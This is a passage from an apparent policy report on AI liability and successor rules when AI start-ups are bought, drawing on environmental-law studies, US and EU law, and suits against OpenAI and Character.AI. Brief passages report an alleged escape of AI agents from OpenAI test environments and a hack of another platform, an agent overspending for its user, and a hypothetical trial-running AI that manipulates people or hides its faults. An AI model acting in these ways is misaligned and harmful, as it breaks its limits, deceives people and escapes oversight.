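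The current version, *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (2026), found that firms whose lenders faced less liability polluted more and cut investment in abatement technology by 14.7 per cent. Their production and employment changed little. Lenders who faced more liability charged more for loans. They may also have kept loans short, which would let them reassess the borrower at each renewal.

In theory, freeing lenders from liability could have raised or lowered pollution. It makes credit cheaper, and firms could have spent the savings on cleaner equipment, but it also gives lenders less reason to press firms to pollute less. The second effect seems to have mattered more in practice, which supports the reasoning of the *Fleet Factors* judges.

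The small effect on production is also evidence against the bankers' warning that liability would leave businesses short of credit, at least for factories large enough to report to EPA. The data reported to EPA would rarely include the petrol stations and scrap yards in the bankers' accounts, and would not include businesses that never opened because they could not get a loan.

All the affected plants were in three neighbouring states, so anything else that changed there around 1996 could distort the result. Bellon checked a dozen measures of state economies, taxes and public finances and found that they had not diverged. Smokestack emissions, which Superfund does not regulate, did not change either. The study probably understates the effect of lender liability, because the comparison group was also affected when banks across the country reacted to *Fleet Factors*, and because the government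 had already promised to follow a gentler rule in its own cases.

### Apex Oil and the cleanup duty that survived bankruptcy

Both of these changes relaxed liability, whereas a successor rule for AI would impose it, and firms may respond differently to the two. A factory can cancel next year's equipment upgrade immediately, but installing one takes money and time. A 2008 court ruling against the Apex Oil Company, which also concerned a successor, is a test of what happens when liability is tightened.

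Apex filed for bankruptcy in late 1987 and re-incorporated in 1989. In 2004 the government sued the reorganised company to make it clean up a site that the old one had polluted. Apex argued that bankruptcy had wiped out the obligation, because it could not do the work itself and would have to pay other firms about $150 million. Chapter 11, the part of American bankruptcy law for companies that hope to keep operating, lets a company shed old claims against it, and a claim is roughly a right to payment. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the Supreme Court had treated a cleanup order as a claim because the state really wanted money.

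On July 28, 2008, a federal trial court in Illinois ruled against Apex. The government had sued under RCRA, which lets it demand a cleanup but not money in place of one, so there was no claim for the bankruptcy to cancel. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, agreed in August 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010. A law drafted on the same reasoning might let an order to withdraw or repair a dangerous model survive a developer's bankruptcy where a claim for damages would not.

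Creditors of polluting companies had reason to worry, because a cleanup that survives bankruptcy uses up money that would otherwise go to them. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities*, followed 563 listed companies from 2004 to 2012. They split the companies by their estimated risk of default just before the ruling. Within each half, they compared companies that produced more RCRA-regulated waste than was typical of their industry with companies that produced less. The ruling should have mattered only to heavy polluters close to bankruptcy, and the results fit that prediction:

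| What the study measured | Heavy polluters near bankruptcy, relative to lighter polluters near bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Bond returns, from a month before the ruling to a month after | about 2 per cent lower |
| Share returns, from five days before to five days after | about 3 per cent lower |
| Average interest rate on the company's debts | 27.7 per cent higher |
| Bank loan rates above the benchmark | 25.4 per cent higher |
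| Steps taken to prevent pollution | 68 per cent more |
| RCRA-regulated releases to land and water | 37.5 per cent lower |

Heavy polluters with a low risk of default showed no such changes. Employment and sales did not fall at the affected plants, so the drop in releases did not come from lower production. The problem that Cohn and colleagues identified affects the estimate for releases but not the one for prevention, which comes from a Poisson regression. Chen and colleagues got similar results for releases with another formula, but that formula has the same problem.

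The timing is a serious problem because Lehman Brothers collapsed seven weeks after the ruling, and the interest rates in the table are from 2009 onwards, when lenders were pulling back from every weak company. The comparison with lighter polluters near bankruptcy partly addresses this, since they went through the same crisis. But Chen and colleagues concede that heavy polluters may have depended more on outside finance, in which case the crisis would have hit them harder even without the Illinois ruling. They also checked highly toxic chemicals that RCRA does not cover and found no drop in releases. This makes a general tightening of pollution policy an unlikely explanation for the fall in emissions, but it doesn't address the problem with interest rates.

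The estimated increases in interest rates and bond yields are also inconsistent in size. These companies had paid an average interest rate of about 3.1 per cent, so a rise of 27.7 per cent adds almost 0.9 of a percentage point. Among companies near bankruptcy, the study estimates that a heavy polluter paid $54 million a year more than a lighter polluter. A 2 per cent fall in the price of a bond with about five years to run raises its yield by only about 0.4 of a percentage point. The rates on old fixed-rate loans do not change when the law does, so the average rate should have risen less than bond yields. It rose about twice as much, which suggests that the crisis accounts for part of the increase.

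The claim that the ruling had effects nationwide is also open to doubt. Only courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin had to follow the Seventh Circuit, yet Chen and colleagues count heavy polluters everywhere as affected. They point out that the Justice Department publicised the ruling, law firms across the country alerted their clients, and EPA increased its RCRA inspections outside the three states. They also found no significant difference between companies inside and outside the circuit. But only about 7 per cent of the companies, at most about 40, had most of their waste inside it, which is too few to detect a moderate difference. Prices would also have fallen similarly across the country if something other than the ruling had caused the fall.

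Prices moved after the trial court's decision, which no other court had to follow, but not when the appeals court made it binding a year later. Investors may have expected the appeal to fail. An earlier study by Ohlrogge covered only companies in the Seventh Circuit, which makes for a cleaner legal test but with a tenth as many companies.

The evidence on prevention is more consistent. Plants did less to prevent pollution when lenders gained protection from liability in 1996 and when parent companies gained it in 1998, and they did more when creditors lost protection in 2008. All three changes are in the direction that liability theory predicts, and each was measured against a different comparison group.

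### Buyers after the 2002 defence

Unlike those changes, the 2002 defence altered what the buyer of a polluted site owed. In a conference poster, *Creditor Control of Environmental Activity*, Jason Chen tested whether that protection made the existing owners of such sites less careful.

The reasoning is that a lender may have to seize a borrower's property and sell it, so if pollution lowers the sale price, the lender has a reason to keep the property clean. Once a buyer can escape liability, polluted property sells more easily and the lender has less reason to prevent pollution. By this reasoning, the price a future buyer would pay gives the present owner a reason to limit pollution, which is very close to the argument for successor liability in AI.

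The defence protects buyers from liability under Superfund but not under RCRA, so industries whose waste falls mostly under RCRA gained little from it and serve as the comparison group. The poster also compares companies that had recently broken a financial condition of a loan with companies that had not. Breaking such a condition gives the lender the right to call in the loan, and with it the power to demand changes. The poster tests whether pollution rose after 2002 in the industries that gained from the defence, and whether it rose more at companies whose lenders had this power.

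Ground pollution rose by 14 to 25 per cent among companies that had broken their loan conditions, but changed little among companies in good standing. Emissions into air and water did not change. According to an earlier version of the poster, the increase came from less effective abatement, while production did not rise, and it was greater where lenders had more bargaining power.

The result suggests that removing a buyer's liability reduces the care an owner takes before any sale. It also suggests that the price a buyer would pay mattered only where someone with power over the company was already thinking about selling its property. Managers of sound companies with no sale in view seem not to have responded. Sound companies may also have shown no effect because the defence requires buyers to limit releases after the purchase, which gave companies that were buying land a new reason to be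 careful. Venture investors who sit on a start-up's board and plan to sell the company resemble the lenders in this study more than they resemble the managers of a sound factory, though this is only an analogy.

This is the only one of these studies about buyers, and it is weaker evidence than the others. In its strictest version, which compares plants of the same parent in the same year, the coefficient is 0.171 with a standard error of 0.088, significant only at the 10 per cent level. The poster measures pollution as the logarithm of one plus pounds, so Cohn and colleagues' objection applies to the whole result. The 2001 recession had also just pushed weak companies into breach, and they might have neglected maintenance anyway.

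### What the rules did to old industrial land

In 2002, Congress worried about idle land. Leas and Hannaman quote a warning that nervous lenders would leave old industrial property "abandoned and unused". Drafters of an AI rule should expect a similar objection, that start-ups would go unsold.

Liability alone need not stop a sale. If a site would be worth $5 million clean and the expected cleanup costs $2 million, a buyer can offer $3 million, and the seller will usually accept because keeping the land would mean paying the $2 million anyway. The sale fails if the expected cleanup costs more than the land would be worth clean, or if the buyer cannot tell how bad the pollution is and assumes the worst. It can also fail if the sale itself increases the bill.

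In a paper on joint and several liability under Superfund, the economists Howard Chang and Hilary Sigman showed that selling land can increase the total liability the buyer and seller expect. Suppose the government has an even chance of winning a $10 million case against any one defendant, and the outcomes are independent. If it can sue only the seller, it expects to recover $5 million. After a sale it can sue both the seller and the buyer, and it collects the full amount if it wins either case. The probability of that is 75 per cent, so it expects to recover $7.5 million. The sale raises the two parties' combined expected liability by $2.5 million, and they can't remove that increase by adjusting the price. They will go ahead only if the land is worth at least that much more to the buyer than to the seller. Chang and Sigman later examined federal cases and found that the government recovered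 substantially more when it had more defendants to pursue.

Sigman also compared American cities under different state liability rules. Where states imposed joint and several liability, industrial land in central cities was cheaper and more of it stood vacant. The lower prices mean that buyers deducted expected liability from what they paid, as the Michigan judges had predicted in the power-press case. The vacancies mean that, even with this deduction, some land went unused that somebody would otherwise have redeveloped.

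For an AI start-up, the extra cost of a sale could be much larger, because the seller often cannot pay for the harm. The hospital start-up expects to pay $1 million if it stays independent, while a buyer rich enough to cover the whole harm would expect to pay $20 million for the same risk. Under a successor rule, the sale therefore has to create $19 million of extra value before both sides gain. That $19 million is harm that patients would otherwise bear without compensation, so it is not waste. But if nobody buys the start-up, it can keep selling its model with no more money than before to pay for the harm, unlike a polluted lot, which stands empty if nobody buys it.

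## Establishing what AI liability there is to inherit

A buyer that takes over the hospital start-up's liability owes the families only what they could have won from the start-up. The earlier figure of $20 million assumed that every victim would sue and recover in full. If victims recover only a share *q* of the harm on average, then for a buyer rich enough to pay,

expected inherited liability = *p* × *q* × *L*

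If there is a 2 per cent chance of $1 billion in harm and *q* is one quarter, the buyer will deduct $5 million from the price. Patients still bear the other $15 million of expected harm. No successor rule can shift that amount to the buyer, because the target was never liable for it.

In the United States, *q* depends mainly on which claim a victim can bring. Negligence requires proof that the developer was careless, and product liability requires proof of a defect. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities requires neither, but courts rarely apply it.

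### Negligence

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung 2024) explains that negligence law already covers AI developers, because everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. A victim must show that the developer fell short of that standard, that the failure caused the harm, and that the harm was foreseeable. Courts usually treat a breach of a safety statute or industry standards as strong evidence of carelessness. Compliance with regulations helps a defendant but normally doesn't rule out liability.

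So the families would have to show that a careful developer would have run tests the start-up skipped, and that those tests would have caught the fatal combination. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks plaintiffs will often fail to prove this. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares the problem to a driver who runs someone over in a large SUV. A court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a big vehicle. It will similarly ask whether a developer ran the standard evaluations, but probably not whether releasing a poorly understood model was reasonable. On Weil's account, a developer that followed standard practice would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

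Causation is also hard to prove. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. When an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) causes harm, the user may not have chosen the harmful step and the developer may not have foreseen it. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) gives the example of a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos. Overnight, the agent committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs.

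Under California's AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Because the law covers modification, it applies to a buyer that retrains the target's model. Courts can also sometimes infer fault without understanding how a model works. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, makes this point in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* with the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light.

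*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, would keep negligence as the main rule but change it in two ways. The first is a wider duty of care, so that victims could recover for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. The second is a malfunction doctrine, which would let a victim take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, or plainly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect. A model that approved a lethal prescription would arguably meet that test. The doctrine would raise *q* for the families, but the start-up could still try to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

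### Strict liability for dangerous activities

People who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger must pay for the resulting injuries however careful they were. Weil argues that courts should apply the same rule to developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe, so a developer could follow every best practice and still release something dangerous. The responsible choice may then be to wait, but a developer has a financial reason to wait only if it must pay for harm regardless of its precautions.

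Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Judges weigh social value along with the size of the risk, whether care can reduce it, and how common the activity is. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges are reluctant to lengthen the list of dangerous activities and usually don't apply strict liability to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control. That would weaken the hospital families' claim, because the start-up had installed its model on the customer's premises. A developer that runs its model on its own servers would find it harder to argue that the model had left its control.

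Calo's prediction is the safer one for anybody valuing a target today. A legislature could still impose strict liability on AI developers by statute, without asking judges to stretch an old category. Whether it should depends largely on who receives the benefits of AI. Weil reasons that if the benefits exceed the risks, developers can cover their liability by raising prices and continue at about the same pace. This works if developers and their customers capture most of the benefits, as Weil (2024) maintains in *The limits of liability*. Ramakrishnan thinks that much of the benefit goes to other people, and defends negligence partly because it takes that benefit into account. A strictly liable developer would pay for all the harm to outsiders while earning nothing from the good it did them, and might hold back models that are worth releasing. Neither writer measures how much of the benefit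 goes to outsiders.

Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, and that no change to the liability rules will fully fix this. A successor rule could make this worse by giving founders another reason to skip hard tests. A test that finds a danger leaves a document that a victim's lawyer can use and that a buyer will read before making an offer. Ramakrishnan proposes regulation before release, with government or neutral experts checking that developers look for risks properly.

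### Is a model a product?

Product liability lets an injured buyer or bystander recover for a manufacturing defect, a defective design or an inadequate warning. Lawyers often call it strict liability, but van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture, parts of which work much like negligence and vary by state.

Product liability law applies only to products, and it is unsettled whether software is one. In the few cases decided by 2024, courts most often held that software did not count unless it came inside a physical object. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over the design of a chatbot app to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which the company and its co-defendant Google later settled on undisclosed terms. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains that defendants resist the product label because it would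 subject chatbots to a well-developed body of law, including punitive damages in some cases.

Whether a court classifies an AI model as a product or a service affects whether victims can win at all. It also decides whether the product-line rule of *Ray v. Alad* can apply to an acquirer in the states that accept it. If a court treats the prescription model as a service, the families lose the easier claim and probably cannot use the product-line rule against the acquirer.

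Even a favourable ruling on chatbots would leave gaps. Ramakrishnan identifies three areas that product law fits badly: theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), open-source release and a developer's internal use. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped from their test environments at OpenAI in July 2026, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI was using those agents internally and had not sold them to anybody, so a victim would have to rely on negligence, and a successor rule limited to defective products would not help.

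### The European answer

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for defects without proof of fault. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of personal data. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

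A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer too. Where product-safety law has no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part it did not affect, but this is harder to prove for a retrained model than for a mechanical product such as a lawnmower.

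This reverses an incentive in American law, where a buyer might escape the product-line rule by retraining the target's model. In Europe, heavy retraining can make the buyer fully liable for the version it then supplies. But the European rule covers only the modified product. A buyer that leaves the start-up's old installations alone does not become their manufacturer under that rule, so the hospital families would still need a successor rule.

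### The suits against OpenAI

The largest group of American cases concerns OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had the technology to stop dangerous conversations, and used it to block requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm. If a judge decides that ChatGPT is not a product, the family can still pursue the negligence claim.

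More families sued, and California's courts combined the cases into one proceeding in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* describes the proceeding as arising from the GPT-4o model. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits in July 2026 and that lawyers expected 50 or more. Swift thought the litigation could last for years. Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. By December 1 the proceeding included 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

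Cases elsewhere test other theories:

| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | Status or defence |
|---|---|---|
| Estate suit in federal court, San Francisco | ChatGPT contributed to a man's killing of his mother and himself | In April 2026 the judge refused to dismiss or pause the case |
| Seven suits over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada | OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account but did not alert the authorities, and ChatGPT was defective | Filed in federal court in San Francisco in April 2026 |
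| Suit over the Florida State University shooting | ChatGPT encouraged the attack | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss it |
| Suit over the death of a woman with epilepsy | ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing her medication | Filed in California state court |

The April ruling was a limited victory for the estate. The judge found that the state cases would not resolve every claim, but did not decide whether OpenAI is liable (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In the Florida State case, OpenAI argues that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no duty to alert anybody (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The Tumbler Ridge families have a stronger answer to that argument because OpenAI had already flagged the account for planning gun violence (Michigan Public, 2026). The epilepsy suit comes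 closest to the hospital example (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*), and buyers would learn more about medical AI from its outcome than from any of the others.

Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. In November Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies in California. They are asking for a court order, not damages, so that suit could restrict how a buyer runs an acquired business without making the buyer pay compensation.

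A buyer pricing a target can count the claims from the filings but can't tell what each is worth. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families who were still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. Settlement terms are often confidential, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that most viable injury claims settle before judgment, so the value of a claim may stay hard to find even after the first cases end. Besides product defects, the suits allege a failure to warn the police and false claims about safety, which a successor statute covering only product defects would leave out.

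### Penalties without compensation

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are the main state laws on frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small developer could become a large one when a big company buys it.

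Both laws penalize failures to publish, to report, to tell the truth about risk or to follow the company's own framework, rather than the harm itself. In California, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). New York's amended law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $3 million penalty is 0.6 per cent of a year's sales, while the catastrophes these laws address involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

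Victims cannot sue under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, because section 1427 rules out any reading that would "create a private right of action". Section 1424 preserves rights and remedies under other law, so a victim can still sue for negligence and may be able to use a breach of the developer's framework as evidence. A successor rule written into either statute as it stands would pass on only a few million dollars in penalties. To pass on more, it would need to refer to ordinary injury claims.

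Congress could raise or lower *q* for the whole country. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced three months earlier, would protect developers from civil suits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish certain information about their models. Under the RISE Act, the hospital start-up might owe the families nothing, in which case its buyer would have no liability to inherit. Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in January 2027. Congress is also divided over children's online safety. A Senate bill would require platforms to take reasonable care in designing features that increase minors' engagement,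 while the House passed its KIDS Act without that duty.

### What Superfund has that AI law lacks

A buyer of polluted land knows much more about what it may inherit than a buyer of an AI company does. Under Superfund, the government can order a cleanup, or pay for one and bill the liable parties, without an injured plaintiff or proof of carelessness. A consultant can also sample the waste in the ground and estimate the cost of removing it. AI liability at present consists of possible lawsuits by people who may not yet have been hurt, under rules that courts are still working out.

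A legislature could copy part of this by letting an agency warn users after an AI incident, pay to repair damaged systems and have a dangerous model withdrawn, then recover the cost from whoever owns the model. New York already requires a large frontier developer to file a new disclosure statement when ownership of a model changes, so the state would know whom to bill. That claim would be easier to value than a jury award. It would not replace private suits, because the agency would recover only the cost of containing an incident, and families would get nothing for a death.

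### Harms too large to compensate

A successor rule raises the limit on what victims can collect from the value of the target's assets to the value of the buyer's. This helps when the harm exceeds what the target could pay. If the hospital start-up is worth $50 million and its buyer $500 billion, victims of a $1 billion disaster could collect in full from the buyer but only a small fraction from the start-up. A disaster costing $5 trillion exceeds both companies' assets, so the buyer has no more reason than the start-up to care whether it costs $5 trillion or $10 trillion. Weil adds that after a sufficiently large catastrophe there may be no working court to sue in. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges also sometimes limit damages because they consider enormous liability unfair.

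Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of catastrophe before one occurs, through punitive damages in near-miss cases. For example, an AI system running a drug trial might struggle to recruit patients and manipulate people into joining, some of whom then suffer serious side effects. The harm is small enough to compensate, but it shows that the system can deceive people to reach a goal and might have done far worse elsewhere. Weil would have the court add damages for that larger risk.

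The arithmetic shows how much this depends on the frequency of warnings. Let *H* be the harm from a catastrophe, *n* the number of near misses for each catastrophe, and *M* the most that a court could collect from a developer and its insurers. To make the developer bear the whole risk, each near miss must cost it *H*/*n* in punitive damages. The court can collect that sum only if

*H* ≤ *n* × *M*

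If *M* is $10 billion and there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, the method covers harms of up to $10 trillion. With only 10 near misses, it covers up to $100 billion. Weil concedes that the method fails if near misses are rare, as they would be with a system that could hide its faults until it was able to do great damage. In that case, Weil would consider requiring government approval before release, as with medicines.

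American constitutional law is a further obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times compensatory damages would rarely be lawful. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. If the trial patients prove $2 million in injuries, a nine-to-one ratio allows $18 million in punitive damages, but charging for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe would take $1 billion. Weil also acknowledges that courts would need far better methods for estimating such risks than now exist.

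Ramakrishnan and van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that liability can only supplement regulation. Weil replies that nobody knows which safety rules to write, and that developers are better placed than regulators to judge their own systems. A successor rule can work alongside either position, so the disagreement matters less to a drafter than it seems to. But if a legislature adopts punitive damages for near misses, it must specify whether they pass to a buyer. Courts usually justify punitive damages as punishment for the defendant's own conduct, so they might not apply them to a buyer. The buyer would then inherit the patients' $2 million but none of the punitive damages for the larger risk.

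## Deciding which deals pass the liability on

Once a legislature has settled which claims victims can bring against a developer, it must decide which deals make a buyer liable for those claims. The parties will usually choose a form of deal that leaves the buyer free of them. The hospital start-up's owners could hand their model to the large technology company in at least six ways. Under current law, only a merger directly into the buyer reliably makes the buyer pay the families.

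### Buying the company or its business

A direct merger needs no new rule, because the surviving company already owes whatever the start-up owed. After a share purchase, the claims stay with the start-up, which becomes a subsidiary. At first the families lose nothing, since the subsidiary still has its $50 million in assets. But the buyer will probably move the model, staff and customers into its own business, and the subsidiary may then have nothing left to pay the families. A statute could make the buyer liable from the day it moves them. Making the buyer liable from the day it acquires the shares would go much further than *Bestfoods*, because it would set aside limited liability for every parent of an AI company.

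A successor rule would change the most in asset purchases, where the four traditional exceptions don't help the families. A statute could make anyone who buys substantially all of an AI business liable for harm from systems the business supplied before the sale. The date of supply is a better test than the date of injury, because the start-up installed the fatal copy before the sale and the patients died six months after it. The statute should also count a buyer's purchases over a year or two together. Otherwise the buyer could take the code in March and the customer list in June, and claim that it never bought the business.

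### Buying or retraining the weights

If the technology company bought only the model's weights, without the start-up's name, staff or customers, it would be liable for the copies it supplied itself but not for the start-up's old copies. This would be true even in California, because the product-line rule applies only to a buyer that takes over the business.

Whether a new rule should change that depends on what the seller keeps. A start-up that sells a copy of its weights for $30 million and stays in business has more money to compensate its victims. If it instead gives up every right to the model, pays out the cash and closes, it has in effect sold its whole business, and the buyer should be liable as if it had bought the company.

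A company can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new data, and sell the result. People harmed by the new version can sue that company directly, so they need no successor rule. Making the company answer for the original developer's past harms would be hard to justify, because many companies fine-tune models that anyone can download, often without paying the developer, and the developer is usually still in business. A drafter should exclude companies that fine-tune models unless they also bought the developer's rights.

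### Licence-and-hire deals

In a licence-and-hire deal, the licence is usually non-exclusive. The start-up's founders and key staff leave, but it continues as a separate company and keeps its product, name and liabilities. Nobody has bought its shares or business, so present successor law does not apply.

The non-exclusive licence also usually lets the parties close the deal without waiting for an antitrust review. American companies must notify the government before large purchases of shares or assets. An exclusive licence can count as an asset purchase, but a non-exclusive one normally does not.

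*Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* already described this as an emerging pattern in 2024. Five deals show how it has grown. Most of the sums come from press reports because the companies disclosed little.

| Deal | Reported sum | Who moved | What the start-up kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Two of three founders and most staff | Its technology, which it turned towards business customers |
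| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | $330 million | The chief executive and many staff | Its technology and a smaller team |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and dozens of staff | The chatbot app and its users |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and some researchers | The coding product, the brand and most staff |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $20 billion | The founder, the president and other staff | Its cloud service |

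The companies left behind have fared very differently. Within days, Cognition, another start-up, agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf. Character.AI's owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It had more than $50 million in debt and planned an auction, with an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

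Google had paid 135 times that bid for the licence and the people. Other bidders may raise the price, and the business had weakened in the two years between the deals. Even so, a successor rule that covered only buyers of the company would apply to whoever wins the auction, not to Google. The families also could not count on the start-up still having the $2.7 billion, since much of it was going to buy out investors, according to press reports at the time.

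Antitrust agencies have already considered whether these deals are effectively acquisitions. In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team, together with the licence, was a merger it could review, but cleared the deal because it did not expect serious harm to competition. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened inquiries into the Microsoft and Amazon deals in 2024. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the Character.AI deal to avoid review. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency would look at whether companies were using such hires to escape merger rules.

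The British approach would suit a successor statute because it is based on what the buyer ends up with. The statute could treat a company as having bought the business if, within a year, it licenses the start-up's main model and hires either the founders or most of the technical staff. Requiring both conditions would protect ordinary hiring, since an engineer who changes jobs should not expose the new employer to lawsuits against the old one. Founders may also move again. Noam Shazeer, who co-founded Character.AI and returned to Google in the 2024 deal, now works at OpenAI, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

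### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The Character.AI deal also led to the best test so far of whether victims can hold the large company liable. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google.

Setzer died about five months before Google's deal, so the deal could not have caused his death. Only a successor rule could have made Google liable because of the deal, and Garcia's lawyers did not plead one. They relied instead on Google's earlier dealings with the start-up and its founders. The founders had developed chatbot technology at Google, which refused to release it, citing its safety policies. They left in 2021 to start Character Technologies. In 2023 Google supplied the company with cloud computing and received a convertible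 note, a loan that can turn into shares.

Google replied that it was only an investor, a cloud provider and a former employer, and that it had never used the start-up's technology in its products. Insurance Journal (2025) quoted Matt Wansley, a professor at Cardozo School of Law, as saying that tying liability to Google would not be easy. Sheila Leunig, a lawyer who advises AI start-ups, called the liability question valid but said Garcia would have to show that Google was actually running Character.AI.

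In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) let the case against Google proceed without such proof. The judge had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, and accepted two main theories:

- **Component maker.** A company that supplies a part is liable if the part was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially helped to build the part into a product and so made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and supplied the chips it needed to run. The judge noted that building on technology Google had already made public would not have been enough.
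- **Aiding and abetting.** This theory requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help with it. The judge inferred knowledge from Google's internal research on the dangers of its earlier model, LaMDA, and found substantial help in cloud services tailored to the start-up.

The finding on knowledge could be challenged. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, pointed out that the judge could not yet consider whether either company had since fixed the problems that Google's staff identified. The technology trade group NetChoice (2025) supported Google's request for an early appeal over the cloud services.

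Google did better on the theory that came closest to successor liability. Garcia argued that Google had unjustly profited by gaining access to models trained on users' data, including her son's. The judge rejected this because Florida law requires the plaintiff to have directly benefited the defendant, and Google had obtained the models from the start-up. The judge allowed only a narrower claim, that Google had received her son's data, not just models trained on it. By this reasoning, a licensee is not liable to a victim for unjust enrichment just because it paid for technology that the victim's data helped to build.

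Garcia's lawyers also alleged that the founders had left behind "a shell of a company". They used this to argue that the founders and the start-up were legally one, so that a Florida court could hear claims against the founders even though they lived elsewhere. The judge did not decide the point and gave Garcia time to gather evidence.

The court never decided whether Google was liable. In January 2026 Garcia settled with the start-up, its founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The judge dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The filings contained no admission of liability and no terms (Nolan 2026, *Google and Character.AI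 agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*), so the public does not know how much Google paid, if anything.

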